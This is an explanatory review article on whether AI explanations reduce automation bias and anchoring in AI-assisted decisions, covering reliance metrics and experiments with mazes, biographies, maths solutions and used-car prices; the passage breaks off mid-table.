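# Explanations as a remedy for automation bias and anchoring in AI-assisted decisions: where the evidence says they work

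## What are automation bias and anchoring, and how is a reduction measured?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies an answer, score or estimate, and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist may see a proposed category beside a mammogram, or a car buyer may see a predicted fair price beside a listing. The advice is often right, and people often decide better with it. But they also tend to accept wrong advice, which is the usual sign of automation bias, and to stay too close to the first figure or answer they see, which is anchoring.

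Researchers have long proposed explanations as a remedy for both automation bias and anchoring, reasoning that people would notice bad answers if they could see why the system gave them. Some experiments support this and many do not, partly because researchers measured improvement in different ways. For example, a group given explanations can make more correct decisions overall but also accept more of the system's mistakes.

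### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a writer overlooks "form" typed instead of "from" because the spellchecker didn't underline it.

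The research began in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Experience offers limited protection. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience.

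Jovchevski and colleagues count a decision as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments shows automation bias, but if there were no visible discrepancies, the pilot simply received bad advice. They also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the evidence within their reach, from a strong form, in which people look at the evidence and defer to the machine anyway. An explanation that puts the relevant evidence in front of someone could plausibly cure the weak form. It is less clear how it could help someone who has already seen the evidence and trusts the machine more.

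The size of automation bias depends on what people would have done without the machine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe for simulated patients. Each scenario contained one genuine prescribing error, and a drug reference was always available. Students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without computer alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the error and flagged a safe medicine instead, they missed the error in 77.8% of scenarios. They also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of these scenarios, compared with 7.4% without alerts. Because students missed many errors even without alerts, automation bias accounts only for the rise of 28.7 percentage points in missed errors, not the full 77.8%.

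The bias also occurs with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

### Anchoring

A shop that crosses out €120 on a label and writes €80 beneath it is using an anchor. The crossed-out figure makes €80 look cheap, whatever the goods are worth. Even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor, as *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl and colleagues, 2023) showed in an experiment. Participants in Germany estimated the market price of used cars from real listings with the asking price removed. Some listings appeared with an advertisement for garages priced at €60,000, which loaded three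 seconds before the car's details. The average estimate was €10,419 with the advertisement and €9,419 without it. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, but sensible inference would not have produced it, because the price of a garage is irrelevant to the value of a used car.

Psychologists have two main accounts of why anchoring happens. In the older one, called insufficient adjustment, people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop too early. For example, a buyer who sees a car listed at €7,500 and thinks that is too much might go down to €6,800 and stop there because it seems plausible, even though €5,500 would have seemed just as plausible.

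Adjustment alone cannot explain all anchoring effects, so the selective accessibility account proposes that people test the anchor as a hypothesis, such as whether a car could be worth €7,500. On this account, they think of evidence that fits the hypothesis, such as the car's low mileage or the good condition of its seats. Even if they then reject €7,500, those thoughts remain easy to recall and influence their final estimate. Haag and colleagues note that people may fail to correct for the effect because they produced the biasing information themselves.

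The two accounts of anchoring have different implications for explanations. If people adjust too little, anything that keeps them thinking longer might help. If they mainly retrieve thoughts that fit the anchor, a list of reasons for the AI's answer could strengthen the anchor by adding to those thoughts, and reasons against the answer would work better. The two processes could both occur in the same person.

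Anchoring and automation bias overlap when the first figure a person sees is the machine's output. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, a 2026 study, considers teachers who receive a report such as "AI content: 87%" before they assess an essay in detail. A teacher who then finds ordinary sentences suspicious has anchored on the number, and one who also disregards the student's handwritten drafts shows automation bias by letting the number outweigh contrary evidence. There is disagreement about whether following informative advice should count as anchoring.

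### The kinds of explanation, and the hope behind them

The explanations in these experiments vary considerably. One type, feature attribution, shows how much each input contributed to the AI's output. The used-car experiments used SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, to plot how each feature of a car raised or lowered its predicted price relative to the average for its market segment. For images, feature attribution is usually a heatmap highlighting the regions that most influenced the answer.

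Example-based explanations show similar cases instead of inputs. DHInsights, a trade publication, reported in 2026 on a *Nature Medicine* study in which physicians and laypeople judged photographs of skin lesions. One form of help was a set of images of similar skin conditions. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for one answer over another, or reasons for and against the same answer. Some designers present evidence on each possible answer without recommending any. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) discusses this hypothesis-driven approach.

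Natural-language explanations give reasons in sentences. Experts wrote many of the earlier ones, and language models now write most of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds for questions from a law-school admission test.

The original hope was much the same for all of these formats. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, summarise it as the intuition that people who see an incorrect explanation will scrutinise the prediction more carefully. In their experiments, an AI suggested one of four exits from a maze, and some participants also saw its route. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so the explanation clearly exposed the error.

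Most explanations don't make an AI's errors obvious. An explanation helps a person correct a wrong answer only if the reason it gives is visibly wrong and the person looks at that reason, recognises the flaw and then works out the right answer. Any of these steps can fail. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that common explanation methods only approximate what a complex model does, so the explanation itself may be incomplete or misleading. A price prediction can be far off even when every feature in the explanation plot looks reasonable, and a language model can write a fluent argument for a false conclusion.

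### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

Whenever a person accepts or rejects advice, one of four things happens. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are both appropriate. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Researchers usually report each as a rate:

- overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice
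- error recovery = wrong advice rejected and the correct answer given instead ÷ all wrong advice

A made-up example shows why the rates have to be kept separate. An AI judges 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 80. One group of people sees only the AI's answers, and a comparable group also sees explanations.

| | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
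| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 82% |
| Underreliance | 12.5% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 70% |
| Error recovery | 40% | 30% |

With two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer picks the correct one, so the first group gets 70 + 8 = 78 cases right and the second gets 76 + 6 = 82. Accuracy rises by four points, but overreliance also rises, from 12 to 14 of the 20 wrong answers. The explanations made people more willing to accept whatever the AI suggested, which raised accuracy because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. A researcher who reported only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped people catch the AI's errors.

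The gain also depends on the AI. In a two-option task, if *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of right advice that people accept and *o* the overreliance rate, then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o*)

If the two groups kept their habits but the AI were right only half the time, the group without explanations would score 63.75% and the group with them 62.5%. The groups would score the same if the AI were right in about 57% of cases. Above that accuracy these explanations look beneficial and below it they look harmful, even though people respond to them in the same way.

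*Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report for NASA, describes an early experiment in which an automated aid improved students' overall performance but also biased them. Eighty students ran simulated flights in which they tracked a target and watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But when the aid failed to announce six events, students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

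Low overreliance alone also doesn't show that an explanation helped. In the example, a person who rejected every suggestion would have zero overreliance but only 20% accuracy. An explanation usefully reduces automation bias only if people accept less wrong advice without rejecting a comparable amount of correct advice.

Guessing can also count as overreliance. When there are two options, people who guess at random without looking at the AI's advice will still agree with it half the time, so a study will record 50% overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits partly for this reason, because guessing then produces 25%. The 60% in the example is only ten points above the rate for guessing between two options, but the people in it evidently weren't guessing, since they accepted 87.5% of the right advice.

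When a task has more than two options, the overreliance rate also no longer determines the error recovery rate. With two options, one rate is always 100% minus the other, but someone choosing among five can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one. An explanation that only makes people suspicious will therefore reduce overreliance in such a task but may not improve error recovery. Cohen and colleagues count a recovery only when the participant rejects the AI's answer and selects the correct one, which is a stricter test and closer to what a patient or client would care about.

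None of these rates show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A person who accepts a wrong suggestion may already have held the same wrong view. To find out, researchers ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again, which psychologists call a judge-advisor design. Matschak and colleagues call it a negative consultation when a person changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong AI advice, and a positive consultation when a person corrects a wrong first answer by following right advice. Of the 12 wrong suggestions that people accepted in the example, perhaps 7 matched what they already believed and 5 replaced a correct answer. Overreliance would still be 60%, but only those 5 would be negative consultations.

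Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, used this design with 26 British general practitioners, who each prescribed for 20 simulated patients before and after seeing computer advice. The advice was right 70% of the time. Over the 520 cases, correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. The doctors switched from wrong to right in 13.1% of cases and from right to wrong, called negative consultation, in 5.2%. These roughly 27 harmful switches all came from the 156 cases with wrong advice, so the rate among those cases was about 17%. Rates of negative consultation from different studies are comparable only when they use the same denominator.

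### Measuring the pull of a number

For prices, probabilities and other estimates, accepting and rejecting are too coarse, because most people end up somewhere between their own figure and the machine's. The weight of advice records how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 52 has moved 12 of the 20 units towards the advice, a weight of 0.6. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It is above 1 if they overshoot the advice and below 0 if they move away from it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and researchers have to leave the case out.

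It is tempting to read a high weight as a strong bias, but moving towards good advice is not an error. If the true value is 60, the person in the example has cut an error of 20 to one of 8 and should have moved further. If the true value is 40, the same step has turned a perfect estimate into one that is off by 12. People do not know the truth when they decide, so the sensible weight depends on how accurate they and the AI usually are. When the errors of both are independent and average out to zero, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

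*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *m*²)

where *s* is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's errors and *m* that of the machine's. Two equally good estimators should meet halfway, at 0.5. A person whose errors are typically twice as large as the machine's should give its advice a weight of 0.8. For that person 0.6 is too little, and an explanation that lowered it to 0.4 would have made things worse, even if the result looked like less anchoring.

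The anchoring index approaches the matter from the other side. Researchers assign people at random to a low or a high anchor and compare the average answers:

anchoring index = (mean answer after high anchor − mean answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

With anchors of 20 and 80 and mean answers of 35 and 59, the index is 24 ÷ 60 = 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the mean answers differed by as much as the anchors did. One advantage of the index is that nobody has to give a first estimate, which can itself become an anchor. However, the index describes groups, not individuals.

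If the anchors are arbitrary, an anchoring index reliably above zero indicates bias, because the anchors contain no information about the right answer. An AI's estimate is seldom arbitrary, so people who answer high after seeing a high estimate may be anchoring or learning from it, and the index alone doesn't show which.

Haag and colleagues measured anchoring on asking prices more simply, as the distance in euros between a participant's estimate and the listing price, but this measure has the same problem. One Opel Corsa in their experiment was listed at €7,500, although their model put its fair price at €5,193. Another was listed at €8,480, close to its fair price of €8,256. Staying near the listing price was a mistake for the first car but good judgment for the second. The researchers therefore analysed fair, moderate and unfair prices separately, just as one would separate right advice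 from wrong. However, they judged fairness by the model's prices, which were off by about 10% on average.

### What to compare an explanation with

An AI's explanation nearly always comes with an answer, and the answer alone changes what people do. Comparing people who have no AI with people who see both the answer and the explanation can show only whether the two together help. To measure what the explanation adds, a study also needs some participants to see the answer without an explanation, which researchers call a prediction-only condition.

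Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one after the other. Their 27 participants solved abstract visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or generated by a language model. Accuracy was 37.0% at the start, 49.8% after the AI's choice and 48.8% after the explanation. Anyone who compared only the first and last scores would have credited the explanation with a gain of almost 12 points, but all of that gain came from seeing the AI's choice.

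People became more confident after they read or saw the explanation, but they were not right more often. On a five-point scale, their confidence was 3.66 before any advice, 3.61 after the AI's choice and 3.81 after the explanation. This is a good reason not to accept ratings of trust, confidence or understanding, which many studies of explanations collect, as evidence that a bias has shrunk.

One weakness of a staged design is that participants had already committed to an answer twice when the explanation appeared, and some may have been reluctant to revise it again. Answering first can also change how people treat advice, because it makes them think before they can accept it. Designers use this effect deliberately, and call interface features that produce it cognitive forcing. In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues instead gave separate groups the AI's answer alone and the answer with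 an explanation. This avoids the problem but needs many more people.

Researchers measure overreliance on the cases where the AI is wrong, and those are usually few. In the second experiment, each participant saw four wrong answers in ten puzzles. In the maze research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants given the smaller mazes saw six in thirty. One changed decision therefore shifts a participant's overreliance by 25 percentage points in the puzzles and about 17 in the mazes, so a ten-point difference between two small groups may be due to chance.

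## When does an explanation make an AI error easier to catch?

Checking an AI's answer takes effort, sometimes as much as working out the answer without the AI. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains the total by listing an estimate for each ingredient. To check the list, a person has to guess the calories in the rice, the chicken and the sauce, which is no easier than guessing the total. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this may be why explanations so often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments.

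### Solving, checking or accepting

On one account, a person who receives AI advice can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. People weigh the effort of each option, not necessarily consciously, against how much they value a right answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking so easy that people prefer it to accepting the answer. It changes little if they would have solved the task alone anyway, or if the explanation is hard to check.

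A made-up example shows how this works. A right answer in a maze puzzle is worth 10 points to someone, and effort costs points too. The AI is right 80% of the time. Solving a hard maze costs 4 points and always gives the right exit. Checking the AI's route costs 0.5 points if a line on the maze shows it and 3 points if a list of written directions does. If the check reveals an error, the person then has to solve the maze as well. In an easy maze, solving costs 0.5 points and the two kinds of check cost 0.3 and 1. The average gain from each option is:

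| | Accept | Solve alone | Check a highlighted path | Check a written path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 8.0 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Hard maze | 8.0 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| Hard maze, right answer worth 50 points | 40.0 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 46.2 |

In the easy maze, people do best to solve the maze themselves or check the AI's answer, so they catch its errors with or without an explanation. In the hard maze, someone who sees only the AI's answer does best to accept it. A highlighted path makes checking the answer better than accepting it, but a written path doesn't. When a right answer is worth 50 points, even someone without an explanation does better to solve the maze than to accept the AI's answer.

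In this example, checking beats accepting when

cost of checking < (1 − *p*) × (value of a right answer − cost of solving)

where *p* is again the AI's accuracy. For the hard maze the limit is 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to 0.3 and even the highlighted path would not be worth checking. A more accurate AI therefore needs explanations that are even easier to check, or people will stop looking at them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation study, gives its simulated users the same three options and includes the work of correcting a detected error in the cost of checking.

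### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the correct one of four possible exits from mazes on grids of 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 cells. Six people first tried the mazes without AI, and the researchers kept only small mazes that all six solved and larger ones that at least one person got wrong. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback on their answers and then worked without feedback.

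When an AI suggests the wrong exit from a 50×50 maze, a participant who sees only the suggestion has to search among 2,500 cells and back out of dead ends. A participant who also sees a highlighted path can trace it from the entrance. The path follows several corridors, as a real route would, then goes through a wall and on to the suggested exit. The participant hasn't solved the maze but now knows that this route fails, and can look for a way to another exit.

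The researchers designed the explanations so that every right suggestion came with a valid path and every wrong suggestion came with an impossible one. Participants could learn during practice that an impossible path always meant the suggested exit was wrong, even though in principle another path could have led to the same exit. Few real explanations separate right answers from wrong ones so reliably.

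In the main estimates for overreliance below, a positive number means more overreliance in the first condition named. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference.

| Study | Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer only vs highlighted path, 10×10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Answer only vs highlighted path, 25×25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
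| 1 | Answer only vs highlighted path, 50×50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Written vs highlighted path, 25×25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Written vs highlighted path, 50×50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 4 | Bonus of $0.01 vs $0.50, 50×50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Answer only vs highlighted path, 50×50 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The paper gives no unit for these estimates, but they are probably differences in log-odds, the usual scale for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. They can't be percentage points, because one interval in Study 3 extends to 153.76 and a rate can't fall by more than 100 points. If they are log-odds, the 1.74 for the largest mazes means the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. Someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 15% of them with it.

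Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw a highlighted path. Within each half, some people worked on small and medium mazes and others only on large ones. The path clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes. An exploratory analysis found that it also raised overall accuracy there, so people weren't just rejecting more of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

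The result for medium mazes is inconclusive, since its interval includes both no effect and a large one. The researchers also didn't test whether the effect was bigger in large mazes than in medium ones. Study 1 therefore shows that the path helped in large mazes, but it is weaker evidence that the benefit grew with difficulty.

In Study 2, another 170 people saw the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong exits than people in Study 1 who saw highlighted paths, and did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer. The written directions contained the same route and the same error, but participants had to trace each step onto the maze themselves to find it.

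Study 3 tested 31 new participants on the large mazes. For 16 of them, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, it turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. The study was exploratory, with roughly 45 wrong suggestions in the blue condition. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, which made it more of an error alarm than an explanation, and a system that could detect that its path crossed a wall could look for another route instead.

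Study 4 tested whether people check more when a right answer is worth more. Its 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. The study also repeated the large-maze comparison between answers alone and highlighted paths, and again found less overreliance with the paths. This replication with new participants is the best evidence that highlighted paths reduce overreliance, at least for mazes.

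Study 5 measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50 credits, then fell if they accepted it and rose if they refused. After five choices, the gap between 100 and the final offer was the amount they would give up. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones (interval 5 to 29). In medium mazes, where 100 credits were worth ten cents, they gave up about 19 credits more, or about two cents, for a highlighted path than for a written one (interval 10 to 28 credits).

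All five studies used mazes, partly because an earlier attempt with another task hadn't worked. Vasconcelos and colleagues had pre-registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text and the AI highlighted the passage containing its answer. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not look large. Many participants without highlights said they had skimmed or searched the text, and the researchers concluded that even five paragraphs were too easy to search. This fits the cost-benefit account, but it also means the account's main support comes from a task chosen to suit it. *WebXAII* (2025) rebuilt the maze experiment to demonstrate its open-source software, not to repeat the study.

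### Easy and hard biographies

An experiment at LMU Munich seems to contradict the maze results. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession for each biography. About half of the participants also saw highlights from LIME, a feature-attribution method, marking the words that had counted most for and against the suggestion.

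The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, then

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

A biography scores 0 if everyone chooses the same profession, and 1 if answers are spread evenly over the five professions, because the most popular answer gets only 20%. If 84% choose the same profession, the score is 0.2.

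Every participant saw 14 biographies with correct AI suggestions and five with wrong ones, which were drawn from a separate set of 14. The researchers included the correct suggestions only to make the AI look reasonably accurate and didn't analyse them, so the experiment can't show whether the highlights also made people reject good advice.

For the biographies with wrong suggestions, converting the log-odds in the paper's models into percentages gives these rates for a typical participant:

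| | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose the AI's wrong profession** | | | |
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| **Chose the right profession** | | | |
| Easy | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Medium | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Hard | 34% | 18% | 20% |

On the easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right profession more often. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared on the hard ones. Even on the easy ones, the highlights undid only about half of the harm caused by the wrong suggestions, so people with highlights still did worse than people who had no AI.

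The evidence for this pattern is fairly thin. The highlights' effect changed with difficulty by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.039), but the two AI groups did not differ significantly at any of the three difficulty levels. The easy level contains only three biographies. The statistical models allowed for differences between participants but not between biographies, so one unusual text could have produced much of the result.

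A different problem with the hard biographies is that people who agreed with the AI may not have been deferring to it. They could have read the text carefully and reasonably reached the same answer. One biography describes a woman with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI chose "professor", which counted as wrong because the dataset lists her as a psychologist. Among people who worked without the AI, about half chose the same answer as the AI on the hard biographies, and only a third chose the listed one.

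### Hard to solve or hard to check

Explanations helped most on hard tasks in the mazes but on easy tasks in the biographies. These findings conflict much less once we distinguish how hard a task is to solve from how hard the AI's answer is to check.

A large maze is hard to solve because the search is long, but someone who doesn't know the right exit can still catch an error in the AI's path by seeing that it crosses a wall. The hard biographies take no longer to read than the easy ones, and they are hard because two professions both seem plausible. If the highlights show that the AI relied on the word "research", the reader still has to decide whether research suggests a professor or a psychologist. That is the original question, so checking the AI's answer is as hard as classifying the biography.

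Written paths in the large mazes were laborious to check, and they didn't reduce overreliance either. Both experiments therefore suggest that explanations help little when a task is hard to solve and the explanation is hard to check.

The results for easy tasks are harder to reconcile. The cost-benefit account implies that explanations should make little difference when people can easily solve the task themselves, and the researchers detected no difference in the small mazes. Zhang and colleagues expected the same for easy biographies but found a benefit. The biographies may have left more room for improvement. People seldom chose the AI's wrong answer on the easy ones when they worked alone, but accepted it about a fifth of the time when they saw it. Perhaps they read less carefully once they had an answer, and the highlights drew some of them back to the text. The experiment didn't measure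 how people read, and because it used only three easy biographies, the benefit may be due to chance.

The title of the Munich paper is too strong as a general rule. People can check a maze path without knowing the answer, because the rules for a valid path are clear and the evidence is in front of them. When they have to rely on their own judgment of the case, as with the biographies, they probably need to know the answer first.

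### Verification as the condition for help

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, turn this into a general theory. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer. A proof that a system constructs afterwards can be useful if a person can check each step, while an accurate printout of a large model's weights doesn't help anyone decide a case.

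Their model is a type of computer science problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

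The same explanation format, such as highlighting, can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, a reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. But if an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", a reader can't tell from the highlight that the review goes on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call such cases "plausible but wrong" and think they are common.

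An AI can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. A person who catches a real error must still find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and whose explanations always show users when it is wrong. A user who is 80% accurate alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with this AI, and one who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Both would catch every error, but the second would correct only half of them.

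To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and the remaining three showed it even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published. Deciding whether an explanation "enables verification" takes some judgment, and knowing which studies succeeded could have influenced their decisions.

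The theory also makes testable predictions. In one proposed maze task, people have to say which of three exits is closest to the start. Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because it doesn't show how far away the other two exits are, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would.

Verifiability alone may not be enough. The highlighted passages in the abandoned Wikipedia studies let people verify the answer, as in the Einstein example, but had no large effect. If people could find the answer nearly as fast by skimming, the highlights saved them little time. An explanation probably has to make checking possible and also make it take much less effort than finding the answer without the explanation.

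A mathematical result in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) helps explain why the effort of checking matters so much. Most explanations are computed only from the case and the AI's answer. A perfect reasoner who already has both gains nothing from such an explanation, because it contains no new information. For example, a perfect reasoner would see the way through a maze at once and not need a highlighted path. If these explanations help real people, they do so by making information easier to find or use.

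Guo and colleagues also used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate how much information several kinds of explanation provide on their own about the right decision. Feature attributions and similar past cases all provided much less than the patient's data did. A doctor with one of these explanations would still have to examine the X-ray, so checking the AI would involve much of the work of making the decision.

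Explanations can overcome this limit by including outside facts. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that improving the score requires outside information suited to the subject.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Two recent experiments come close to testing verifiability directly. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to check. Each of its 125 participants reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems, judged whether the reasoning was correct, and pointed to the faulty step if it wasn't. Some saw ordinary paragraphs. Others saw the same steps one at a time with coloured variables, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities.

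People detected 73.5% of errors in the paragraphs, 80.6% in the coloured steps, 82.5% in the code and 85.6% in the diagram. They were also faster with the diagram than with the paragraphs, taking 57.9 seconds per problem instead of 64.7. This resembles the difference between written and highlighted maze paths, but the task is closer to what people do with language models.

However, the new formats also added a summary of the problem, so layout may not account for the whole gain. Zhou and colleagues also told participants to look for errors, so their results show that people can check better when checking is easier, but don't show whether people who are free to accept an answer would choose to check it. The researchers did not include a prediction-only condition.

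Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared explanations with source text. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation without the article.

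Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the averages for accuracy and acceptance imply very different rates for right and wrong answers:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (approximate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
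| Wrong answers accepted (approximate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The explanations were the fastest to use, but people who relied on them accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the paragraphs. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this result, because a reader can check an answer against a quoted paragraph, but an explanation without the article gives them nothing independent to check it against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased acceptance of right ones.

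The experiment's design probably made the explanations look worse than necessary. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it was given, though its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong answers anyway. Participants therefore had good reason to mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check. Every group also saw the answers with some form of support, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations were worse than no support.

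However, people who saw the paragraphs rejected more of the right answers (about 16%) than people who had the full article (9%). When the answer was a simple fact, such as a study's location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, accuracy was highest with the full article, and significantly higher than with the explanations. One paragraph can confirm that a study took place in Scotland, but a reader may need the whole article to check a list of every threat to a species.

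## Do explanations weaken anchoring?

The maze and biography experiments tested whether people reject a wrong answer. But anchoring is a matter of degree, since a person can see that a figure is too high and still end up too close to it. In AI-assisted decisions, the anchor may be a figure from outside the AI, such as a seller's asking price. An explanation could help here by supplying other information. The anchor may also be the AI's own answer, which most explanations support, or a first impression of the system, formed from a few good or bad answers and carried over to later ones.

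### Asking prices as anchors

In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (2019), Wang and colleagues proposed that feature attributions could counter anchoring because people would consider other answers if they saw how the inputs contrasted with one another. Haag and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested the proposal, so they ran two with used cars.

In the first experiment, 260 people saw six car listings with their real asking prices and estimated each car's actual market price. One group had no support. A second saw a traffic light, which was green if the asking price was within 10% of the model's price, yellow if it was within 20%, and red otherwise. A third saw a SHAP plot of the model's price, and a fourth saw both. The second experiment used the same cars without asking prices and compared 130 other people with and without SHAP plots.

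SHAP plots alone had no statistically significant effect on how close people's estimates stayed to the asking price. Haag and colleagues' regression gives little support for their conclusion that the traffic light, alone or with a plot, reduced the effect of an unfair price. The table shows the average distances in euros between estimates and asking prices, calculated from the regression's coefficients. The last row shows how far the model's price was from the asking price.

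| | Fairly priced cars | Moderately priced cars | Unfairly priced cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 5,465 | 6,589 | 5,325 |
| Traffic light | 3,549 | 5,079 | 5,784 |
| SHAP plot | 4,751 | 6,271 | 4,315 |
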